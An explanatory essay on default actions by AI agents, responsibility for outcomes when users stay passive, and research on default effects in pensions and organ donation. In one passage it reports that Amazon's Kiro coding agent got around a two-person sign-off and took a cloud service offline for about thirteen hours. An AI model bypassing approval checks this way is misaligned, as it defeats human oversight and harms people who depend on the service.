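# Default actions taken when users stay passive, and who is responsible for them

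## What happens when the user does nothing

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. For example, an employer may automatically enroll new staff in a pension plan, a phone maker may ship its phones with location tracking on, and a magazine may renew subscriptions until readers cancel. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or paying bills, toward a goal someone has given it. These agents have introduced another kind of default, the default action, which an agent takes on a person's behalf unless that person stops it. Many people never change the defaults they encounter, so whoever chooses the default often chooses the outcome. This raises the practical question of what an agent should do when nobody replies, and the moral and legal question of who is responsible for the result when the person affected never said yes or no.

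Suppose a personal assistant runs in the background with access to its user's email and card statements. It finds a subscription that renews tomorrow and that, judging by the sign-in emails, the user hasn't used in months. It could tell the user that it will cancel this evening unless they object. It could ask whether to cancel, and wait for an answer. Or it could do nothing, and the seller would charge the card in the morning.

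Any of these could turn out badly. If the user has forgotten the subscription, renewing it wastes money. But the user may share the account with a sister, or keep paying because the service holds ten years of photographs, and sign-in emails won't show either.

### The vocabulary

If the assistant asks before cancelling, cancellation is opt-in, because it happens only if the user says yes. If the assistant cancels unless the user says no, cancellation is opt-out. The seller had already made renewal opt-out, so a user whose assistant asks first faces opt-in cancellation and opt-out renewal at the same time. Both terms therefore need to be tied to a specific action, since calling the whole arrangement "opt-in" leaves out the renewal.

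An assistant that stays out of the matter leaves the seller's default in force, so it isn't neutral. The default-setter is whoever decides what happens if the user does nothing. Here that is the seller, until someone takes over the role by switching on a mode that cancels unless stopped. That person or organization may be the user, an employer, or the company that built the assistant.

Under active choice, no option is preset, and the user must choose before going on. For example, the assistant might hold back the day's calendar until the user taps "cancel" or "keep". This gets an answer from everyone who opens the app, but if a user doesn't open it before tomorrow's renewal, the seller's default still applies.

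A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve or decline one particular action before an agent takes it. A standing permission, such as "cancel anything I haven't used for ninety days", is an approval the user gives once that covers many later actions. Commercial agents offer both. According to *Safety and approvals*, a help page for Mistral AI's agent Work, a user who gets a prompt can allow the action once, decline it, or choose "Always allow", after which Work stops showing prompts for that function for the rest of the session.

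From the outside, an agent acting on a standing permission looks just like an agent acting on a default. It cancels, and no prompt appears. The difference is in the history: one user agreed to a rule in March and the other never agreed to anything. (Whether the user who agreed in March had this subscription in mind is a fair question, and standing permissions raise it all the time.)

A veto window is the time in which a person can stop an announced action before the agent carries it out. In the example, it runs from the announcement until this evening. Work also has a stop button, but it doesn't provide a veto window because it applies to actions already under way. Mistral AI warns that the button may not help, and that users should treat an action as done once it has reached the outside service.

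With these terms in place, the outcomes fit in a small table.

| Setting | User wants to cancel and says so | User wants to keep it and says so | User does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel unless stopped | Cancelled | Renews | Cancelled |
| Ask first | Cancelled | Renews | Renews |
| Assistant does nothing | Cancelled, if the user thinks of it unprompted | Renews | Renews |

The first two rows differ only in the last column. Whether the assistant asks first or cancels unless stopped changes the outcome only for people who don't reply. For anyone who reads the message and replies, the only difference is the bother of replying.

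If 200 of 1,000 users reply "cancel", 100 reply "keep" and 700 don't reply, cancel-unless-stopped ends 900 subscriptions and ask-first ends 200. The difference of 700 comes entirely from the users who didn't reply, and it would be the same however the other 300 had split. This assumes that the same people reply under both settings. In practice, some users who are happy to cancel would reply when asked but not when told that the subscription will end, though their subscriptions end either way.

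### Content, inattentive, absent or unable

A passive user is one who neither approves nor objects. People end up there for quite different reasons.

A satisfied user has read the message, likes what is about to happen, and sees no need to reply. An inattentive user has received the message but hasn't read it, or has swiped it away. An absent user is on a long flight, or on holiday and not checking their phone. A user who is unable to respond may know what is coming and want to stop it, but be in hospital, locked out of the account, or unable to find the right control.

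If an assistant sends a message at nine in the morning and has no reply by evening, it can't tell from the silence alone whether the user is content, on a flight, or in the hospital. A read receipt or a calendar entry that reads "flight to Singapore" might help narrow down the reason. A designer who wants the assistant to treat these users differently needs more than the missing reply to tell them apart.

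Even what a content user is content with depends on the setting. They are glad to see the subscription end under cancel-unless-stopped, and glad to see it renew under ask-first, where silence leads to renewal. If silence counts as agreement, then the same person ignoring their phone on the same day agrees to cancel under one setting and to renew under the other.

### Two neighbouring levels on a 1978 scale

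Engineers studied this problem long before software assistants existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of the job a computer should take over. It includes a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use. The scale runs from level 1, where the human does the whole job, to level 10, where the computer does the job if it decides the job needs doing and tells the human only if it decides the human should know.

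At level 5 of the scale, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and their level 6 gives the human a restricted time to veto before the computer goes ahead. "Level 6" has therefore been used for two different conditions, and only the earlier one guarantees the human plenty of time.

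The assistant that asks first is at level 5, and the one that cancels unless stopped is at level 6. The assistant that does nothing leaves the user at level 1, at least for this decision. An assistant that cancelled tonight and only then told the user would be at level 7, where the user has no chance to veto.

Going from 5 to 6 is one of nine steps on the scale, and it changes little for a user who answers every message. But it reverses what happens when the user is passive, which the numbering doesn't show.

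The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has a more general objection to the scale. Its single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman (2020) proposed measuring the two separately so that designers could aim for a lot of both. The subscription example partly supports this, because two assistants at level 6 can leave the user with very different amounts of control. The user has plenty if the assistant gives a week's notice and can restore a cancelled account, but almost none if it gives ten minutes' notice in the middle of the night.

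A product can also move between levels. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, can ask its user for feedback but in some cases proceeds if the user gives none, according to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT. A user who sees it pause to ask a question could reasonably assume it will wait for the answer.

### Always-on agents in 2026

Silence has few consequences with an ordinary chatbot, because the program stops when the user stops typing. The first agents for the general public were fairly similar. OpenAI released Operator, which could use a web browser, in January 2025, and Futurism reported that it would ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email.

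Newer agents keep working when the user leaves. OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each one has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can suggest or complete next steps while its user is elsewhere. Dots also start conversations. In *Dots opens up* (2026), the reporter Sabrina Ortiz describes setting one up on a whim and then getting notifications about things it had flagged, without having given it anything further to do. When an agent starts conversations, its user has many more occasions not to reply.

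Some of the advertised uses come close to the subscription case. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of December 2, 2026, describes a dot that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. Another notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy without needing approval, but starts a refund request only after the user approves. Users can choose what a dot does on its own, and dots are meant to ask before sensitive actions, so for much of what matters these agents operate at level 5 unless the user changes the setting.

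OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says eligible Enterprise workspaces will get dots starting November 18, 2026 unless the administrator opts out. An administrator who does nothing therefore makes dots available to the whole company, but an employee who does nothing won't have one, because each employee has to create their own.

Coding agents have gone further. OpenAI's Codex can run most commands freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off area, and in manual mode it asks a human before doing anything outside it. In its newer Auto-review mode, a second agent reviews those requests, and OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. Anthropic's Claude Code has a comparable auto mode. These modes help because a person running several agents at once can't have them all halt every few minutes. OpenAI gives the example of an agent waiting for permission to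 fetch google.com. But the modes also leave the person passive for nearly every action the agent takes, even if they are paying attention.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, reviewed 695 publicly documented incidents involving deployed agents. They concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. They also concluded that someone sets this amount at deployment, so the same model on the same task can fail differently in two setups. The researchers found all 12 of their failure types at both low and high autonomy, which is some reason to doubt that having the agent ask first is enough to prevent failures.

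However, the incidents can't show whether opt-in or opt-out works better. Press reports rarely record what approvals an agent needed, so Wang and colleagues used two bands of autonomy. The high band includes both users who approve the agent's proposals and users who merely watch, so it doesn't separate level 5 from level 6.

### User, deployer and developer

Three parties are involved in any default action: the developer, the company that makes the AI system; the deployer, the company or person that uses it on others' behalf or in its own work; and the user, the person for whom the agent acts. With Dots in an Enterprise workspace, OpenAI is the developer, the customer company is the deployer and the employee is the user. When someone buys a personal subscription, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as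 taking on "ongoing responsibility", but "responsibility" there means a continuing job, and the phrase doesn't specify who is accountable for a mistake.

Suppose a bank offers the subscription assistant in its app, and the assistant cancels an account that the user wanted to keep. The user had until evening to object and didn't. The bank turned on cancel-unless-stopped for all its customers. The developer built that mode and decided that users needed only until evening to object. Any of the three could have prevented the cancellation, and each can blame the other two.

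Some of the people affected are not among the three. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, got around a two-person sign-off and took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. The sister in the subscription example is in a similar position. She shares the account, but the assistant sends its message to the user, so she finds out when she can't log in.

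## Why people stay with what is set for them

Some of the 700 users who didn't reply in the subscription example would never have seen the message. But people also leave a default alone when they have seen it and would be better off with something else. Changing it takes effort, which they put off. They may take the default as advice, or treat it as their starting point and feel any change as a loss. These causes need different remedies. Shortening a form, for example, won't help someone who believes an expert chose the ticked box.

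### Effort and delay

Changing a default takes physical work, such as finding the right page and the password, and the mental work of deciding what to choose instead. If people keep defaults because of this effort, more of them should switch when switching is easier.

Choukhmane (2019) used records from 34 American workplace pension plans in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* and estimated that employees behave as if the effort of changing their contribution rate cost them about $250 each time. Earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars because economists assumed that a worker who didn't sign up lost tax relief and employer contributions for good. In Choukhmane's model, workers can catch up by saving more later, so a smaller cost is enough to explain why they wait.

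Effort alone can't explain why someone would lose $300 to avoid $50 of trouble, but delay can. Suppose that changing a setting costs effort k now, and that each day with the wrong default costs l later. A present-biased person, meaning one who gives extra weight to today, multiplies all later costs by b, a number below 1. Acting today costs k. Acting tomorrow means one more day's loss and then the same effort, which seems today like b(k + l). Someone who expects to act tomorrow therefore puts it off when k > b(k + l), or

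(1 − b)k > bl

If k = $50, l = $10 a day and b = 0.7, the left side is $15 and the right side is $7, so the person waits. The numbers are the same the next morning, so they wait again. After 30 days they have lost $300 by putting off a $50 effort, which they still have to make.

The person keeps waiting because they believe they will act tomorrow. If they knew that waiting meant a three-day delay, the cost of waiting would seem like 0.7 × ($50 + $30) = $56, and they would act today. A person with b = 1 wouldn't wait, because each day of waiting adds $10.

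The formula also shows what would help. With these values, the person acts at once if the effort falls below about $23. A deadline works too. If today is the last chance to change and the wrong default would otherwise run for another 30 days, the choice is between $50 now and 0.7 × $300 = $210, and the person acts. A reminder does nothing in this model, because the person hasn't forgotten. (Real people do forget, so reminders may still be worth sending.)

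Choukhmane cites a 2018 randomized trial on saving in Afghanistan, in which Blumenstock and colleagues found some evidence that mental effort and present bias both lead people to stay with a default.

### Advice and starting points

People may also assume that whoever set the default had a good reason for it or wanted them to accept it. Researchers call this implied endorsement. It should weaken when people distrust whoever set the default, and *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 study by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers that found this. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) suggests that policymakers who don't mean a default as a recommendation should tell the public so.

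Some defaults probably carry more of this implied advice than others. In *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, Tannenbaum compares automatic enrollment with a default of not enrolling anyone. Both affect what people choose, but automatic enrollment has the larger effect, which Tannenbaum attributes to people learning more from it about what the default-setter thinks. That seems plausible, since someone has to decide to enroll people, but they may be left out only because nobody considered the matter.

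The last cause is reference dependence. People judge options against a starting point, and a loss from that point tends to weigh more than an equal gain. Someone who thinks of the default as already theirs will notice what they would give up by switching. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, which holds that people recall reasons for one option before turning to the other, and that the first reasons make later ones harder to recall. If people consider the default first, they recall more reasons for choosing it. Getting them to consider the alternative first should therefore weaken the default's effect.

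### The light-bulb experiments

Dinner and colleagues ran three online experiments to separate effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence. Participants imagined that a contractor had just finished work on their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. For some, these were incandescents, which cost $9 in total and use a lot of electricity. For others, they were compact fluorescents, which cost $54 in total and use less. The contractor offered to swap them with no labor charge.

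In the first experiment, with 190 participants after exclusions, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, and 20.2% chose them when fluorescent bulbs were. Participants listed their thoughts before choosing. Afterwards, they rated how much they had chosen an option because it was easier, because the contractor seemed to want it, or because most people would choose it. None of these ratings predicted who kept the installed bulb. But participants listed more thoughts in favor of the installed bulb, and listed them earlier.

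The second experiment, with 126 participants, also measured effort, by timing the decision. The default effect was about the same size, at 46.5% against 23.6%. If people keep defaults to avoid the effort of thinking, those who decide quickly should keep them more often. The faster half kept the installed bulb 56.9% of the time and the slower half 62.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants who agreed that they had picked the easier option kept the default more often, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the thoughts participants had listed.

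Someone who already prefers fluorescent bulbs will naturally list reasons for them, so the thoughts might have followed from the preference. The third experiment, with another 126 participants, therefore controlled the order in which people listed their reasons. The gap between the two defaults was 39 percentage points when participants had to start with reasons for the installed bulb, but only 7 points, too small to distinguish from chance, when they had to start with reasons for the other bulb.

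Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order of thoughts eliminates the default effect. Their experiment is good evidence that thinking about the alternative first can offset a default, but weaker evidence that defaults work through the order of thoughts. The groups they compared differed both in which bulb was installed and in which bulb they considered first. A default effect of 23 points and an order effect of 16 would produce the 39-point gap when they work in the same direction and the 7-point gap when they work in opposite directions.

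Effort also played little part in the scenario, because switching took only one word to a contractor who was already there. Every participant had to answer, so none was a passive user. M. L. M. Yam and Gilad Feldman have argued that, because the bulbs were already in the ceiling, the experiments measured status quo bias, the preference for keeping what is already in place, rather than the default effect. Chambers (2023), in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, approved their plan for a replication with 1,500 American adults that would test the two separately.

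Pension records suggest a different leading cause, the effort of opting out. Choukhmane found that fewer employees took part when employers raised a default contribution rate that was already above zero. The effort of opting out explains this well, because an employee who would rather save nothing may put up with a small deduction but will opt out of a large one. Loss aversion predicts the opposite. Both findings can hold if the mix of causes depends on the setting, as Dinner and colleagues also expect.

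### How large the effect is

The best-known estimate for defaults in general comes from a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people and comparing opt-in with opt-out. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), meaning that opt-out raised uptake by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between people. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the average increase was 27 percentage points.

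The results behind that average varied widely. Opt-out significantly raised uptake in 46 datasets, had no significant effect in ten, and significantly lowered uptake in two. About 98% of the variation between results could not be explained by sampling error. A designer who expects a new default to raise uptake by 27 points could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its effect.

Defaults had larger effects in decisions about buying products or services, and seemed to have smaller effects in environmental decisions. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that people hold firmer preferences about the environment than about most purchases, but they didn't test this. They also had two trained coders judge how far each study's design would make people see the default as advice, as the status quo, or as hard to change. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or like the status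 quo, though the status quo result weakened under a stricter analysis.

Surprisingly, the difficulty of changing the default made no measurable difference, but the studies hardly varied it, while governments and companies often do. Jachimowicz and colleagues give the example of Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarized statement. Most of the variation remained unexplained even after accounting for the type of decision and all the coders' ratings.

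Some of the underlying studies may also be unreliable. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the 58, a 2002 experiment on health surveys, and found no default effect in either the original scenario or a version about organ donation. Wording mattered more than the default, as participants agreed more often when the request was framed positively.

### Does publication bias explain it away?

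Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the average of published studies can overstate the effect. Researchers have debated this bias mostly for nudges, which change how choices are presented but leave every option open. Defaults are one kind of nudge, along with reminders, simpler labels and comparisons with neighbors.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* and reported an average effect of d = 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques they compared, at 0.62 before the correction. They saw signs of publication bias but judged it moderate.

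Two replies in the same journal disagreed. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) averaged the results of several models of how studies go missing, and the average effect fell to 0.04. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

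Government trials offer a check that doesn't require modeling the missing studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The average nudge in these trials raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic papers. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

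Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the near-zero averages because the corrections behind them assume that effects follow a symmetric bell curve. With a center near zero, that curve implies about as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, yet 91% of the observed estimates are positive. The models can fit this only if researchers found many negative results and never published them. If most nudges did very little and a few did a lot, the data would look much the same without so many missing studies.

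Replication Index also calculates that, within the same models, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44. These figures mostly restate how much the effects vary, because the positive half of any bell curve centered on zero has an average of about 0.8 times the curve's standard deviation. Someone who doesn't know whether a nudge will work can't choose from the positive half only.

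Much of this dispute bears on defaults only indirectly. Maier and colleagues grouped defaults with other "structure" nudges, such as changing the range of options, and didn't estimate the effect of defaults separately. The corrected average effect for that group was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive. For the groups based on information and on reminders or commitments, the evidence favored no average effect. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they cite only the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so they add no independent support.

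Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their own data for publication bias. One method suggested that large effects were missing, and filling them in raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to publish another replication of a strong effect. They also warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as theirs do. The published average for defaults may well be too high, but it would be unwise to apply the corrected figure for all nudges to defaults. The case that the effect vanishes is much weaker for defaults than for reminders or information.

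### When an agent acts within minutes

Most of this research concerns choices that people could revisit for days or years, or that an experimenter put directly in front of them. An AI agent might announce an action and carry it out ten minutes later. Putting off a decision from day to day can't explain why a user fails to object in that time. But when an agent asks first and waits indefinitely, the user can put off answering for weeks. A user who dislikes having the agent act unless stopped may also put off changing that setting, as in the $50 example.

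Effort also keeps people from overriding an agent's default, though it takes a different form. Tapping "stop" is easy, but deciding whether the agent is right may take longer than the ten minutes allowed, especially for a user already tired of frequent prompts.

Implied endorsement probably carries over almost completely, because users can immediately assume that the agent had a reason. An agent that has just gone through a user's email and card statements may well seem to know something the user doesn't. The announcement also sets a default of taking action, which is the kind Tannenbaum found more influential.

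The effect of reference dependence is harder to predict. In the light-bulb experiments, the installed bulb was both what participants already had and what they would keep by default. When an agent announces that it will cancel a subscription unless the user objects, the user has the subscription but will lose it by default, so the sense of loss should push them to object. Once the agent has cancelled, the user starts without the subscription, and the same tendency may discourage them from signing up again.

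Short deadlines may strengthen defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) combines four experiments, one of them with a nationally representative sample, and four pilots. Defaults that carried out the desired action had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had more time. If that holds for agents, users will accept more defaults with a short veto window than with a long one, even when they read the message.

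None of these causes applies to a user who is asleep during the veto window, and a clearer message or an easier button won't change what happens to them.

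## Pensions and organ donation: how far a changed default reaches

More new staff belong to a pension plan when their employer enrolls them automatically, and more adults count as organ donors when their country presumes they are willing to donate. The policies are meant to provide people with money in old age and to increase transplants, but several steps lie between being enrolled or counted as a donor and those outcomes. At many of these steps, somebody else makes a decision or a different default takes over. Researchers have now followed both policies long enough to see where the effect shrinks.

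### The first months of automatic enrollment

A 401(k) is an American workplace retirement account. Employees pay in a share of their salary, and many employers add a matching contribution. Under automatic enrollment, the employer deducts a preset share of pay, usually between 3% and 6%, and puts it in a preset investment unless the employee opts out or chooses a different rate or investment.

In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American corporation that had switched from opt-in to automatic enrollment. They compared employees hired before and after the change. Among those who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, participation was 37% under opt-in and 86% under automatic enrollment. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had changed neither their contribution rate nor their investments, according to a later review that Madrian co-wrote,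 *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had been there only three months, so they had had little time to make changes.

Large initial effects like this are common, though their size varies. Laibson, Madrian and Choi reviewed earlier research and found that participation rose by 26 to 91 percentage points.

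The default contribution rate matters as well as automatic enrollment. One company enrolled new staff at 3% of pay, then changed the default for later hires to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. After 15 to 24 months, 28% of employees under the 3% default were contributing 3% and 24% were contributing 6%. Under the 6% default, 4% were contributing 3% and 49% were contributing 6%. So a low default can keep people at a lower rate than they would have chosen if they'd had to pick one.

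Even the default's effect on participation, which it directly controls, shrinks over time. Beshears and colleagues report that at other large employers, automatic enrollment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months but by 31 to 34 points after three years, because employees hired under opt-in kept signing up. Another employer used active choice before it moved to opt-in. Participation after three months was 28 points higher under active choice, and opt-in took two and a half years to reach the same level. Evidently, many people who don't join at first under opt-in do so later.

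### From 2.2% of pay to 0.6%

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, asked how much of the early effect lasts as savings. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Automatic escalation raises an employee's contribution by 1% of pay each year, up to a cap, unless the employee opts out. The new rules covered only new hires, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They used five years of records for each group and simulated outcomes for employees who stayed longer.

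Their measure needs some explanation. Two employees may pay in the same share of salary and still take very different amounts away from the job. For each employee, the researchers therefore worked out the steady contribution rate c that would have produced the balance the employee ended up with, if investments always earned 5% a year, the employer added nothing and nobody withdrew anything:

c = 12b(1.05^(1/12) − 1) / (1.05^(T/12) − 1)

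Here T is the number of months in the job and b is the final balance as a share of annual salary. For an employee who leaves after two years with a balance of 6.3% of annual salary, c is 3%. If they cash out half the balance, b halves and c falls to 1.5%.

Four of the nine firms introduced only automatic enrollment. The estimated rise in saving at those firms shrinks as the researchers account for more of what happens.

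| What the estimate includes | Rise in saving, as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, projected forward | 2.2% |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8% |
| Employer money that people lose by leaving early | 1.5% |
| Withdrawals, almost all on leaving the job | 0.6% |

The first reduction comes from late joiners. Employees hired under opt-in raised their contributions faster than those hired under automatic enrollment, so the gap narrowed. People were less passive than economists had assumed. At the firms with automatic enrollment, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

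The second concerns vesting, the rule that decides when an employer's matching money belongs to the employee. At four of the nine firms, anyone who left within three years lost all of that money. Between 43% and 90% of new hires, depending on the firm, left within five years.

Withdrawals cause the largest reduction. Employees cashed out 42% of their balances on average when they left a job, partly because of another default. If a departing employee had less than $1,000 in the account and gave no instructions, the employer could close it and mail a check. Almost all the money in accounts that small left the retirement system, compared with about half for balances just above $1,000 and about 35% for those between $10,000 and $20,000.

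Suppose an employer enrolls someone earning $40,000 at 3%, contributes half as much itself, and lets employees keep the match only after three years. The employee changes nothing and leaves after eight months. The account holds $800 of their own money and $400 of the employer's, ignoring investment returns. The employer takes back its $400, and because the remaining $800 is under the cash-out limit, the plan sends the employee a check. Unless they put the money into another retirement account within 60 days, they owe income tax and usually a 10% penalty, and accepting every default has left them with no retirement savings from this job.

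Automatic enrollment creates many accounts of this kind. People hired under the automatic policies were more likely to leave with a small balance, and the share they cashed out was about 9 percentage points higher than for people hired earlier. The two groups behaved similarly when their balances were the same size.

Participation can be a poor measure of saving. At one firm, automatic enrollment raised participation by 72 percentage points in the fourth month, but total contributions rose by only 1.6% of pay because the default contribution rate was 2%. About a fifth of that year's new hires left before the default could apply to them. Another firm had the highest default rate of the four, 5%, but the smallest effect, mainly because its employees already saved a good deal.

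An extra 0.6% of pay isn't trivial, since it puts saving about 19% above the level of earlier hires at those firms. The policy also reduced the share of people who ended up with nothing, by 25 percentage points before accounting for forfeited matches and withdrawals and by 12 points afterwards.

### Automatic increases that people turn down

Automatic escalation had a smaller effect. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Choi and colleagues estimate that adding it to existing automatic enrollment raised saving by 0.2% of pay. The August draft gave 0.3%, as does *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), a summary from NBER, the American research organization that circulated the draft. At firms that introduced enrollment and escalation together, saving rose by 0.8% of pay.

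The escalation figure comes from only two firms and is shaky. It would be 0.7% without adjustment for differences in salary, age and other characteristics between the people hired before and after. The adjustment is reasonable, since the later hires at one firm earned noticeably more, but an estimate that changes this much shouldn't be relied on much to the nearest tenth.

The evidence on opting out is firmer. Across 21 plans with automatic escalation, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Earlier researchers had put acceptance at about 85%, but for most of their plans the data stopped before the first increase was due, so they could count who was signed up for an increase but not whose contribution went up. Most of the increases that did happen would have happened anyway, since employees hired before automatic escalation was introduced raised their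 contributions at a similar pace.

Acceptance may be higher elsewhere. Vanguard, a large investment company that runs many such plans, reports rates of 60% to 63% over the first three years. Choi and colleagues recalculated the gain using those rates and the generous assumption that none of the additional increases would have happened without the default. The gain rose to 0.9% for escalation alone and 1.1% for both policies together.

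Nine firms are a small sample, and the researchers chose them from 86 candidate policy changes because their records were good enough and no other automatic policy interfered. The average could be quite different in a larger group. But the leaks also appear in much larger datasets. In records covering more than two million participants, 40% of departing workers cashed out their whole balance. Choi and colleagues also made some choices that favor a larger effect, such as treating money moved to another retirement account as if it stays there permanently.

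### Saving across a working life

The estimate of 0.6% assumes that people who change jobs get the same kind of plan at the next employer and behave the same way in it. Choukhmane studied moves between different kinds of plan, using 107,795 British job changes from the years when the United Kingdom was phasing in automatic enrollment by size of employer. Some workers moved from a firm that already had to enroll its staff to one that didn't. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new plan than comparable colleagues who had never been enrolled automatically, and they paid in 0.35% of salary less. If automatic enrollment taught people the habit of saving, these workers should have been more likely to join and should have paid in more.

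Nobody has yet followed a worker from automatic enrollment at 25 to retirement, so Choukhmane built a model of a working life. In it, people earn, borrow, lose jobs and decide each year whether changing their contribution is worth the trouble. The $250 estimate comes from this model, and it implies that most people who don't sign up are only putting off saving for a pension. In the American records, the typical worker hired under opt-in had, after three years, paid in as much as the typical automatically enrolled worker.

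The 2019 version of the paper therefore predicts a negligible long-term effect on wealth for most people. Low earners are the exception, because the $250 is the same for everyone and so takes a larger share of a small salary. A default of 3% at every employer leaves the lowest lifetime earners with more at retirement. The published version of 2025, which uses data from over 100 American plans, is a little less stark. In it, Choukhmane describes the gains after three years as modest and finds that automatic enrollment makes savings significantly less unequal.

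People who are more easily moved by a default don't always benefit from it, though. In *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied an employer that matched only contributions above 12%, which made 12% a poor rate to stay at. The employees who stayed there had incomes about a third lower than would be predicted from their contribution rate.

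Smaller retirement accounts don't necessarily leave people worse off. Someone between jobs may need the cash more at 30 than at 70. Beshears and colleagues found that each month under automatic enrollment at small British employers added £32 to £38 to pension contributions but also £7 to unsecured debt, which offsets about a fifth of the added contributions. In Choukhmane's model, a policymaker who is as patient as the employees and has no wish to favor the poor would prefer opt-in, because tax breaks and employer matches already push people to save too much.

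### What a donor register counts

In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent to organ donation in 11 European countries. The consent rate averaged 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in ones. Their finding became one of the best-known results about defaults, and several governments have since changed their laws in the hope of increasing transplants.

But the two percentages count different things. The 15% had signed up, while the 98% had not opted out, including anyone who had never heard of the rule. A parliament could produce a figure like that overnight by changing the default, without any additional transplants.

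Very few people die in a way that allows donation. Donors made up 6.4% of deaths in adult critical care in England between 2014 and 2021, according to *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* (O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues, 2024). Even a person who agreed to donate may not become a donor. Families sometimes override the decision, some patients whose hearts must stop before donation die too slowly for their organs to remain usable, and surgeons may find no suitable organ. The paper cites a study in which fewer than one in five eligible patients donated successfully.

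Changing the default doesn't affect most of these steps. It can't increase the number of patients who die on a ventilator or the number of trained surgeons. Spain, which has the highest donation rate in the world, adopted opt-out in 1979, but donation began to rise only ten years later, after the country had set up a national network of transplant coordinators.

### The family at the bedside

England introduced deemed consent for organ donation in May 2020. The law treats adults as willing to donate unless they have said no or belong to an excluded group. Relatives could previously make the decision themselves, but are now meant to support what the dead person decided.

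Deemed consent has not worked as expected. *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* (McLaughlin and Mays, 2024) reports on a government-funded evaluation in which they and their colleagues examined hospital data and interviewed nurses, members of the public and bereaved relatives. They found that the health service had added deemed consent to the old opt-in system and adapted the old forms. Staff still needed the family's consent for certain organs and for uses such as research. Parliament had deliberately kept the law soft so that nobody could accuse the state of taking organs, and families remained free to refuse. Few people understood deemed consent or gave it the same weight as signing the register.

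Families treat silence as weak evidence of what their relative wanted. In both England and the Netherlands, fewer than half of families agree to donation when the dead person never recorded a choice (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026, *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*). The new default was supposed to bring in donors who had recorded no choice.

In England, the share of families who consented to organ donation fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. The number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,043 in the first year of the pandemic, and had recovered only to 1,207 by 2025.

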